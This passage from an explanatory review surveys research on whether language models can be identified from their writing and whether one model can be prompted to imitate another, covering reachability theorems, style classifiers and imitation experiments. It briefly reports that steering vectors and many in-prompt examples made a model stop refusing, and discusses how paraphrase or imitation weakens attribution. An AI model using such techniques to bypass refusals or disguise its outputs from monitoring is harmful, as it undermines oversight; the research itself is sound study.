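These percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what a prompt can do in a single self-attention layer, the component through which the tokens in a text influence one another. If the fixed text pulls the layer's output too far from the desired one, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The amount that a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can reach more outputs. The theorem does not cover a complete model, which has many such layers and other components between them.

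The main restriction is that every target was a single token. The 97% figure does not apply to longer texts, because each target had its own prompt, whereas a 200-token text needs a single prompt that produces all 200 tokens. The counting limit matters a great deal for long texts, but not for single tokens, because there are vastly more ten-token prompts than tokens in the vocabulary.

### Can some input produce every output?

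Jiang and Haghtalab proved that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are almost always surjective, which means that every possible output has at least one input that leads to it. "Almost always" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of all possible parameter settings, so training is very unlikely to end at one, whatever data or method the developers use.

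The proof relies on a common design in which each layer normalises a list of numbers x to keep its size within fixed limits, computes a correction from the normalised list, and adds that correction to the original x. Because the normalised list is bounded, the size of the correction is also bounded by some number M.

The argument is easiest to see if x is a single number. Suppose we want the output y. Starting from x = y − M − 1 gives an output below y, because the correction can add at most M. Starting from x = y + M + 1 gives an output above y, because the correction can subtract at most M. The output changes continuously as x moves between these two points, so it equals y somewhere in between. For lists of many numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this last step. A chain of surjective layers is surjective, so the result extends to the whole network.

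Jiang and Haghtalab tested this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They chose twenty sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which GPT-2 cannot have seen in training, and twenty-five strings of random words. For each of the 45, an optimisation procedure found an input that made GPT-2 produce it, taking about ten seconds per token.

The theorem's inputs differ from prompts in two ways. A model converts each token of a prompt into a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, before the first layer. The theorem lets the experimenter choose those numbers freely, but a user can only choose tokens, and the numbers required will generally match no token's embedding. The theorem also lets the experimenter choose a separate input for each position in the output, whereas in ordinary generation the model's own output becomes its next input. For these reasons, Jiang and Haghtalab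 say that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts, a limitation they call "arguably reassuring". Elsewhere they write that an attacker with enough information and computing power can elicit any behaviour. That holds for someone who can set the embeddings directly, which requires access to the model's internals. Even then, the attacker must already have the target text, because the procedure starts from it, as in the copying case.

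The paper's appendix shows that surjectivity fails when a model takes its own output as input. The layers together can change a list of numbers by only a bounded amount, so the list computed at the second step lies within a fixed distance of the first step's list, which was its input. No prompt can produce two lists that are further apart than this. But this doesn't prove that there are pairs of tokens no prompt can produce, because many different lists lead to the same token, and an ordinary model feeds back the chosen token's embedding instead of the list it just computed.

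### Internal states that no prompt produces

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change its behaviour by steering. They add a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the intermediate results it computes while processing a text. A steering vector can, for example, make a model stop refusing requests. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under assumptions they consider realistic, almost surely no prompt can produce the same activations without steering.

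This is because only finitely many prompts are short enough for a model to accept, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost never gives exactly another. Mishra and colleagues proved this for random vectors and for the ones researchers normally use, which are the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Somebody could design a vector that reproduces another prompt's activations, but the activations would then diverge at the next token.

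Tests on three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google were consistent with the theorem. An algorithm that reconstructs prompts from activations recovered the original prompts when the models ran normally, but failed at the first token on every steered run. When the researchers used the closest tokens instead, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

This result is compatible with the surjectivity theorem, because Jiang and Haghtalab allow any input numbers, whereas Mishra and colleagues allow only those that come from real tokens. It also does not show that steering can produce texts that prompts cannot. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a request. With 32 or more examples, Meta's model often stopped refusing, as it had under steering, even though its activations had moved further from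 the steered ones. Different internal states can thus lead to similar answers. Mishra and colleagues write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but this claim is sound only for exact internal states. They leave open how close a prompt could come to those states.

### Matching a whole distribution

Distributional match requires much more than reaching one text. If A is the producer and B the target, a single imitation prompt would have to satisfy

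P_A(text | imitation prompt, question) = P_B(text | question)

for every question and every text. A copying instruction does the opposite, since it concentrates nearly all the probability on one text while B spreads its own over an enormous number. There is one way round this. Somebody could collect answers from B and ask A to repeat them, and A's output would then have B's frequencies, apart from copying errors. But B would have written the answers.

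In theory, a prompt could do more than this. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a transformer that can compute any computable function, given a suitable description of it in the prompt. A language model's calculations are computable, so a prompt could describe model B in full and have this transformer run it. The transformer decodes greedily, so the prompt would also have to supply the random numbers needed to sample model B's output.

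The result applies to a network designed for the purpose, with exact arithmetic, and does not show that any trained model works this way. The prompt would also be impractically long. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while a million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most about 2 megabytes, roughly 7,000 times less. A trained producer already has much in common with its target, so the prompt might only need to describe the differences, but nobody has shown how short that description could be.

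A prompt almost certainly can't make one model exactly match the token probabilities of another, separately trained model. In its last steps, a typical model scales a vector to a fixed length and then multiplies it by a matrix to get the token scores. Vectors of a fixed length form the surface of a sphere, which the matrix stretches and rotates into an ellipsoid. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, showed that a model's log-probabilities therefore always lie on an ellipsoid that depends only on its parameters. A prompt can only move them along the surface of this ellipsoid. In theory and in their tests, the chance that an output of one model also lies on another model's ellipsoid was extremely low. They compared four open models and an earlier version of one of them, and each output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that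 produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

The order in which a model ranks its tokens is similarly constrained. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, give a small example with seven tokens whose scores all derive from three numbers. Seven tokens can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but this model can produce only 352 of them. In real models the possible share is far smaller. The researchers recorded 100 complete rankings from a small model, then trained it for one more step, which changed no parameter by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings.

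The top of the ranking is much less constrained. Almost any token can come first in almost any model, and two models can share a long list of top tokens before they must differ. In one comparison, Olmo 3 8B and a further-trained version of it could share the first 2,480 tokens of a ranking before they had to differ. Tokens ranked that low rarely appear in a text. Two models could therefore have clearly different full probabilities and still write texts that nobody could tell apart.

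Attribution depends on how closely A's imitations match B's answers. If a phrase appears in 30% of B's answers and 20% of A's imitations, an investigator who knows both rates and has a set of answers from one of the models needs about 200 of them to identify the model with a 5% chance of error. If a better prompt brings A's rate to within 0.1 percentage points of B's, the same test requires more than a million answers.

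No one has proved how closely a prompt can make one trained model match another. Bhargava and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023, under the name "distributional control". Later work has measured whether prompts can control a single property of the output, such as its length or formality. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls a model controllable over a range of values if prompts can reach every value in that range from every possible start of a conversation. An imitation prompt must similarly work whatever the user asks.

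Cheng and colleagues draw prompts at random to estimate which outputs a model can reach. Suppose they divide a formality score into N bands. If a random prompt reaches a given band with probability at least p, then m random prompts all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one such band is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, which gives the number of prompts needed for any level of confidence. With ten bands and p at 0.05, 104 prompts are enough for 95% confidence that none of these bands was missed.

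In experiments, language and image models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks, and the results depended heavily on the model, the task and the experimental setting. This is a reason to doubt that a prompt could match a whole distribution, which would mean controlling thousands of properties at once. But randomly drawn prompts can miss a value that a rare, carefully written prompt would reach, and an imitator would search for such a prompt. The theory therefore doesn't settle how closely one trained model can imitate another, which only experiments can measure.

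## How recognisable is a model's ordinary style?

A model that imitates another has to close the gap between their ordinary styles, so it matters how wide that gap is. Researchers usually measure it by sending the same prompts to several models and labelling each answer with its source. They then train a classifier on most of the answers and test whether it can identify the source of the rest. If the models all wrote alike, the classifier could do no better than guess. The regularities it relies on make up a model's fingerprint.

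*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) treated each model as an author with its own style. The paper's classifier counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. On texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude, it reached an average F1 score of 0.911 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a source's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that source that are correct.

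### Five chatbots, the same prompts

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they sent each chatbot the same prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of instructions and dialogues, at the default sampling settings. They kept 11,000 answers per model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. To build their classifier, they took LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, and added a layer that converts this list into a score for each candidate model. They then fine-tuned the classifier on the first 512 tokens of each training answer.

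The classifier identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of the validation answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two candidates, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT against DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini against DeepSeek.

This accuracy implies a minimum amount of information in the texts. With five equally likely sources, an investigator starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a classifier with error rate e over K sources leaves at most

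h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

An error rate of 2.9% leaves at most 0.25 of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the source, so an answer supplies at least 2.07 bits on average. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle's claim that a text gives no information about its source therefore depends entirely on imitation. When these chatbots were not imitating, one answer was almost always enough to identify which of them wrote it, even though each could presumably have written most of the others' answers.

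Much of the evidence comes early in an answer. A classifier that saw only the first token was right about half the time. ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly", for instance, and Claude often referred to the prompt with phrases such as "according to the text". Accuracy began to level off at about 256 tokens.

The sampling method was much harder to detect. Sun and colleagues generated answers from a single Llama model in four ways, including greedy decoding and top-p sampling, and trained classifiers to distinguish between two methods at a time. The highest accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

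### Where the style lies

Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained new classifiers on the altered versions to find out which features identify the model. The results therefore show how much identifying information remains after each change. A classifier trained only on unaltered answers would probably do worse on the altered texts than these retrained classifiers did, but the results don't measure that.

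They ran most of these tests on three groups: the five chatbots, four smaller instruction-tuned models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters), and the base versions of those four. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, the further training that makes a model answer requests.

| Version of the text | Chatbots (guessing: 20%) | Instruction-tuned (25%) | Base (25%) |
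|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Prompt asks for one paragraph of at most 100 words | – | 93.0% | – |
| Prompt asks for plain text | – | 91.4% | – |
| Layout only, all words masked | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Punctuation and layout removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
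| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Layout helps identify a model but is not essential. Headings, lists, bold type and similar marks were enough to identify the chatbot 73.1% of the time when every word was masked. Claude, for example, used bold type and headings much less than the others. Yet asking the instruction-tuned models for plain text reduced accuracy by only five percentage points, and asking for short answers reduced it by about three, so other features make up for most of the lost information.

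Shuffling the words destroys grammar and the order of ideas but leaves the frequency of each word unchanged. The classifier still identified the chatbot 88.9% of the time. Some of the differences are in very common words, such as "the", "and", "to" and "of", which Claude used less often than the other chatbots. Shuffling the letters destroys the words too, and accuracy dropped to 39.1% because all the chatbots use letters in nearly the same proportions.

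For the last three rows, another model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrote the answers. Paraphrase and translation changed the wording but lowered the accuracy for chatbots by less than six points. Shuffled words, which have lost most of their meaning, identify the chatbot almost as well as paraphrases do, so the figures don't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that meaning matters more than exact word choice. A paraphrase also tends to preserve the order of the points, the amount of detail and some of the original words. A one-paragraph summary removes much more of this, yet it still identifies the chatbot at nearly three times the rate of guessing. This suggests that the models also differ in what they include.

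Several features of a text therefore each carry evidence of which model wrote it. If someone disguises only the layout, or only the wording, a classifier still has enough evidence to use.

### Does post-training create the style?

Instruction-tuned models were easier to tell apart than base models, at 96.3% against 87.3%, but the two groups did different tasks. The instruction-tuned models answered UltraChat prompts under greedy decoding, whereas the base models continued text from web pages at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty. A response to a request for advice tends to include a greeting, a list and a closing offer of help, while a continuation of a web page tends to resemble the page. The prompts or the sampling could therefore account for some or all of the gap, so it doesn't establish that post-training creates much of a model's style.

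Much of the gap in accuracy between base and tuned models comes from one pair. Classifiers told the base versions of Llama and Qwen apart 81.7% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the tuned versions. For each of the other five pairs, accuracy on the base versions was at least 95.7% and within two points of accuracy on the tuned versions.

Base models also have recognisable styles when given identical prompts. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, gave six base models of about 7 billion parameters the first 50 characters of web pages and let them continue under plain sampling. A classifier trained on a million texts per model identified the source model with 85.0% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. Some of the distinguishing features appeared to come from the training data, such as the strings of X's that web pages use to mask personal details.

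Different training data explain only part of this. Suzuki and colleagues also trained their own models from scratch on identical data. They identified the right model 55.6% of the time among three sizes and 46.1% of the time among three that differed only in their random seed, where guessing would give 33.3%. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training texts. These differences are slight, but they are unintended and arise before any post-training.

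Post-training can overwrite much of a model's existing style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two identical copies of the Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

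Fewer studies compare base and tuned models directly on the same prompts. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), both versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote essays on the same ten topics. The base version produced 28 layout marks and four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version produced five layout marks and no em dashes in about 9,200. In this small sample, tuning reduced stylistic markers instead of adding them. The *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared both versions of GPT-3.5 and found that the effect of tuning depended on genre. Informational writing stayed largely where it was on the benchmark's stylistic scales, but fiction moved further towards one extreme.

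Post-training thus changes style, sometimes drastically, but base models already differ from one another. We can't infer how much each stage of training contributes from the nine-point gap in Sun and colleagues' results.

### Eight families and a thorough paraphrase

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested more recent models and removed clues more systematically. Their main comparison takes one model from each of eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each answered 799 mostly open-ended prompts at a temperature of 1. The researchers split the prompts into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, so no classifier was tested on a prompt it had been trained on.

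They also compared four sets of features. The first covers length, layout, punctuation and repetition. The second covers vocabulary statistics and parts of speech, and the third records which words and short character sequences appear. The fourth is a list of numbers from an embedding model that mainly reflects the text's meaning. The table gives the accuracy of a simple statistical classifier with each set. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

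| Evidence | Original | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Vocabulary statistics and parts of speech | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and character sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

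To remove surface cues, the researchers cut words from both ends of each answer (15 from each end, except in shorter answers), then stripped out formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis. This removed stock greetings and closing offers as well as layout. For the paraphrase, GPT-4o mini rewrote the whole answer without being told which model had produced it. It was instructed to change the wording and sentence structure throughout but keep every claim, the tone, the broad organisation and the approximate length.

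After both treatments, the combined features still identified the source 55.9% of the time. By Fano's inequality, an altered answer provides on average at least 0.77 of the 3 bits needed to choose among eight equally likely models. Generic paraphrase therefore weakens the fingerprint considerably but doesn't remove it, even though one model reworded every text. These results don't cover paraphrase aimed at a particular model's style.

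The starting figure of 81.4% is well below Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, but this does not mean models have become more alike, because the two tests differed. Modarres and colleagues had about 640 training texts per model instead of 10,000, three more candidate models and a simpler classifier. When Sun and colleagues used a simple classifier, based only on the frequencies of single words and word pairs, it reached 85.5% on five chatbots.

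Short extracts are much harder to attribute than full answers. Among answers of at least 400 words that had undergone both treatments, attribution was correct about 50% of the time with the full answer, about 27% with a 50-word extract from the end, and about 22% with one from the beginning or middle. An attacker who publishes many short posts therefore gives an investigator much weaker evidence per post.

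### Close relatives

Models from the same developer are harder to tell apart, because they often share training data and methods. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The 14- and 32-billion versions were the hardest pair to distinguish, with 63.1% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

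Modarres and colleagues found similar overlap among Llama models. The combined features distinguished the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version only 61.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy for any Llama pair was 72.1%, for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy varied widely in other families. It was 82.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small.

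Developers use distillation to train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher", but the two can still differ in style. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish a Llama student from its teacher 74.6% of the time, a Gemma student 77.9% and a Mistral student 99.6%. The Mistral pair must differ in fairly crude ways, because length, layout, punctuation and repetition alone were enough to distinguish them 99.3% of the time.

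The researchers also looked for the smallest detectable change. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with LoRA, which learns a small adjustment to a model's parameters without changing the originals. They then applied the adjustment at strengths from 5% to 100%. Averaged over all strengths, they could use each kind of evidence to tell the adapted Llama from the original about 59% of the time, and the adapted Qwen about 69%. Versions of Llama at neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable, with about 52% identified correctly, and those of Qwen were only slightly easier to tell apart, at 56%.

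An investigator is therefore more likely to identify a model's family correctly than its exact version. But relatedness doesn't reliably predict how similar two models' texts will be, as the Mistral models show.

### New tasks and other languages

A fingerprint is more useful if a classifier can recognise it in answers to prompts unlike those used in training. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on the four instruction-tuned models' answers to one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, two of which contained real users' conversations. Accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%.

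Modarres and colleagues found a sharper drop for some tasks. They chose five tasks, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol draft 40 prompts for each, checked the prompts and left them out of the training data. Accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations. It fell to 39.4% when the models had to combine notes from several sources and 35.9% when they had to rewrite a passage.

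The researchers attribute the fall to the tasks themselves, which require a model to preserve someone else's content and so leave it fewer choices. The classifier had also been trained on other prompts, which could have contributed. A further test supports the researchers' explanation. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted this average from each answer's embedding, leaving only what set that answer apart. Accuracy then rose to 48.8% for rewriting and 53.1% for combining sources, so the shared content had been obscuring some differences between models. An investigator who has only the disputed text can't use this method, because it requires the other models' answers to the same prompt.

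The averages also hide large differences between models. The classifier correctly identified 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites and all of its answers based on source notes, but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's rewrites and 15% of its answers. These figures don't show how often the classifier wrongly attributed other models' texts to Claude, so they overstate how reliable a verdict of "Claude" would be.

Modarres and colleagues then translated the prompts into Persian and Chinese and collected answers in each language. Classifiers trained and tested on the same language were about as accurate as in English, at 86.4% for Persian and 83.6% for Chinese. When classifiers were trained on one language and tested on another, average accuracy fell to 33.4%, still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Sun and colleagues' much higher figure for translation comes from an easier test. Their models answered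 in English, another model translated the answers into Chinese, and the classifier was trained on other answers translated in the same way.

### Models in assigned roles

Many applications restrict a model to a fixed role, which might suppress its style. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) examines a system in which several models assess political statements. The system hides the models' names because earlier work found that models may score a text differently if they know which model wrote it. Dietrich asked whether the models could still be identified from their writing.

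Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements, ranging from claims about the minimum wage to insults directed at the AI, five times under the same system prompt. Answers from Qwen and Llama models formed a fifth class, called "unknown". A model's five analyses of a statement are very similar, so Dietrich put all analyses of each statement in either the training or the test data. A small language model fine-tuned to identify the source of each text reached an average F1 of 0.991 on the test data and 0.978 on 24 new statements. The paper gives the number of texts in the test on new statements as 720 in one place and 600 in another.

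A fixed role did not hide the models' styles, and it may have made them easier to recognise. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept repeating "not verifiable as stated". The texts were also unusually uniform, because they all came from one kind of task, one system prompt and a low temperature of 0.3. The result is good evidence about monitoring this system, but weaker evidence about articles or emails written under unknown prompts.

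The training data included labelled examples from the Qwen and Llama models that make up the "unknown" class, so the classifier learned to recognise those two models as a group. Dietrich calls this an open-world test, but such a test has to include sources absent from the training data. Dietrich did not test whether the classifier would put text from a seventh model in the "unknown" class.

An investigator may not need to train a classifier. When Dietrich gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a text and the names of the four main candidates, it picked the right one 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 40 labelled examples in its prompt, it reached 99.6%. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 24% without examples, on a much smaller sample, so this ability varies widely between models.

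### What the tests take for granted

All of these accuracy figures apply only when the true source is one of the classifier's candidates. If it isn't, the classifier still has to name one of them, so its answer is always wrong. Sun and colleagues showed this with the five chatbots and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, by leaving each one out of training in turn. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT and the rest to other models on the list. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that real cases may involve unknown models. A practical method would need a way to answer "none of these", ideally with a guaranteed limit on its errors.

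The tests also assume fairly familiar conditions. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that attribution is sensitive to the prompt, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Modarres and colleagues add that a commercial model's fingerprint may come partly from the provider's software rather than the model itself, so changing that software could alter the fingerprint. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), model families given almost no instructions wrote about recognisably different things overall, but a single output was often not enough to identify the model.

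None of the accuracy figures comes from a test in which a model tried to write like another model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models still formed separate clusters when the models imitated human writers, which hints that a model's style can also survive an attempt to imitate another model. But imitating another model may be easier than imitating a person, and a prompt or paraphrase aimed at one model could remove regularities that a generic paraphrase leaves.

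## How well can one model be made to write like another?

In August 2026, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another. The producer is the model that writes a text, and the target is the model whose style it copies. The researchers first measured how far the imitations moved towards the target's style. They then trained other models on the imitations and asked those models which chatbot they were.

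### Three chatbots imitate one another

The researchers took 1,000 requests from No Robots, a collection of everyday requests with human-written answers, and had each chatbot answer them in several ways. In the ordinary condition, it just answered the request. In the named condition, they told it to answer as if it were a target chatbot, such as Claude, to imitate the target's approach and wording, and not to mention the target or its developer. In the example condition, they showed it three of the target's answers to other requests, without naming the target, and told it to answer the new request as that assistant would, but not to copy distinctive phrases or unrelated facts. They drew new examples at random for every request.

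Each chatbot imitated both of the others by both methods, producing 12 sets of 1,000 imitations. To score them, the researchers trained a classifier only on the ordinary answers. It identified the source of 82.1% of answers to requests it had not been trained on, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The classifier divides 100 points among the three chatbots for each answer. The researchers compared the points for each chatbot's imitations with those for its ordinary answers to the same requests, and reported how far the points had shifted towards the chatbot being imitated.

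Naming the target moved the score by 6.2 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 9.3), and giving three examples moved it by 21.2 points (9.5 to 33.0). All 12 sets moved toward the target. The largest shift was 37.5 points, when Gemini imitated GPT-4o from examples. The shifts were smaller when measured with a simpler classifier that used only short character sequences, punctuation, formatting and length, and that was right 76.3% of the time on ordinary answers. The imitations may therefore have changed more than the surface of the text.

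Examples work better than a name, which makes sense because a producer that gets only a name has to rely on what its training data contained about the target, and that may be out of date. GPT-4o came out a year before Claude Sonnet 4, so it can't have learned much about how that version writes. Examples supply the missing information, but three examples supply little of it. A habit that appears in one in ten of the target's answers has only a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of appearing in at least one of them.

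### How far short of the target?

An exact imitation would get the same scores as the target's own answers. The classifier's 82.1% accuracy can be used to estimate roughly how large a shift that would require. If its average scores match how often it picks each chatbot, and its errors are evenly split, the target's score would average about 82 points on the target's own answers and about 9 on the producer's ordinary ones. An exact imitation would therefore raise the target's score by about 73 points. On this estimate, naming the target achieved about a twelfth of that increase, and giving three examples achieved less than a third. Even Gemini's imitation of GPT-4o achieved only about half.

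The averages don't show how the shift was distributed. A shift of 21 points could mean that every imitation became slightly more like the target, or that three in ten became indistinguishable from the target's answers and the rest did not change. The difference matters to an investigator with a single text, because in the second case some imitations would be completely misleading.

The shift may also overstate the resemblance. Since the three scores add up to 100, any points the producer loses must go to the other two chatbots. An answer in a style unlike any of the three could therefore raise the target's score just by looking less like the producer's usual writing. Comparing the rise in the target's score with the rise in the third chatbot's would help check for this. If the two rose equally, the answers would have become less like the producer's without becoming more like the target's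 in particular.

### Which chatbot does a student say it is?

The second half of the experiment builds on an earlier one, which found that a model can pick up another model's name from its style. Researchers collected 1,000 answers that a "teacher" model, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, gave to everyday requests. They discarded every request or answer that mentioned AI or a model's identity, then used the remaining answers to fine-tune open models, the "students". They asked each student 22 questions about its identity, such as who had made it, and sampled eight answers to each question.

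The effect was sometimes large. After training on human-written text, OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, identified itself as Claude in 2.8% of its answers and as GPT in 45.5%. Training on Claude Sonnet 4's text instead raised the Claude figure to 52.8%, and training on GPT-4o's text raised the GPT figure to 70.5%.

The likely explanation is that the models' original training data contains a lot of chatbot output, often next to the chatbot's name. Models learn from it to associate the style of Claude's answers with the name Claude, so fine-tuning on that style also makes them more likely to call themselves Claude. In line with this, the effect tended to be stronger in base models with more recent training data. The oldest, Pythia, was the only base model that did not become clearly more likely to call itself GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers.

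Style seems to account for most, but perhaps not all, of the effect. The researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English, with lines such as "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro", and remove the formatting. This nearly eliminated the effect in two of three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, became 66 points more likely to call itself Claude after training on the original answers and 28 points more likely after training on the caveman version.

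In all these cases, the producer and the target were the same model. The August experiment separated them by training students on imitations. If Gemini writes like Claude, a student trained on the result might call itself Claude, Gemini or neither. The three students were a Qwen3.5 base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained each one separately on each of the 12 sets of imitations, making 36 trained students. They then gave each trained student 100 neutral requests, to measure its style, and the 22 identity questions.

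The table gives the average changes in percentage points, compared with the producer's ordinary answers or with students trained on those answers.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Imitations: style, towards the target | +13.7 |
| Students: style, towards the target | +10.6 |
| Students: claims to be the target | +0.3 |
| Students: claims to be the producer | +0.6 |

The students picked up about three-quarters of the shift in style, but their claims to be the target rose by only 0.28 points on average (confidence interval −1.6 to +2.2). They still claimed to be the producer 17.7 points more often than students trained on human-written answers. The researchers repeated the most successful imitation, in which Gemini imitated GPT-4o, with two more random seeds. The students' style moved 30.5 points towards GPT, while their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change that could easily be chance.

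### Does a trace of the producer survive?

One explanation is that imitations carry a trace of the model that produced them, which the classifiers missed but the students learned from. If so, style classifiers would underestimate how much an imitation reveals about that model. The researchers call this the stronger interpretation of their results and acknowledge that they did not isolate the trace.

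A simpler explanation is that the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still gave the producer more points for the student's writing than it gave either of the other chatbots. If a student takes its name from whichever style is most common in its training data, a moderate shift towards the target would not change the name. This would also explain why the students whose style moved furthest were no more likely than the others to call themselves by the target's name, since the target's style rarely became dominant.

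The 17.7-point figure also doesn't isolate what the students learned from the producer. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS both tended strongly to use their own names before this training, and human-written answers suppressed that tendency more than AI-written ones did. So GPT-OSS may call itself GPT after training on GPT-4o's imitations partly because it already did. The comparison with students trained on ordinary answers avoids this problem because AI wrote both sets of training data.

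DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception to the main result. When Gemini wrote the training answers, DeepSeek's claims shifted from the producer to the target by 18.5 points on average. The shift was 28.4 points when Gemini imitated Claude by name and 15.9 when it worked from examples, even though the examples moved DeepSeek's writing further towards Claude's. DeepSeek was also the student that kept some of the effect after the caveman rewriting, so it may respond to the content of the answers as well as their wording. This is a guess based on one student, and most conditions had only one training run.

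The experiment involved only three producers and three students. It measured only which name the students gave when asked, which may have little to do with how they otherwise behave. The results show that style and name can fail to match, but they don't show that a trace of the producer would survive a good imitation.

Other evidence makes a deeper trace plausible. In the cross-language tests, Modarres and colleagues subtracted what the models' answers to the same prompt had in common, and accuracy improved for every combination of training and test language. So some of a model's habits don't depend on particular words. But these were ordinary answers, and a model trying to imitate another could change those habits too.

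### Imitating people

Researchers have studied prompted imitation of people more thoroughly. That task is different, because a person writes less uniformly than a chatbot and usually has far less text online. But these studies show how much a model can learn from a few examples, and they include tests that the August experiment lacked.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether GPT-4o could evade authorship verification, which forensic linguists use to assess whether a particular person wrote a disputed text. They used emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and chats, and tweets. GPT-4o received samples of the target author's writing and rewrote a text by someone else in that author's style. They tried four prompting methods. The simplest was a one-sentence instruction. In the second, GPT-4o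 first wrote its own detailed instructions. The third assigned it the role of an expert mimic and listed features to watch, such as punctuation, rare words and spelling mistakes. In the fourth, it drafted several plans and texts and voted on the best.

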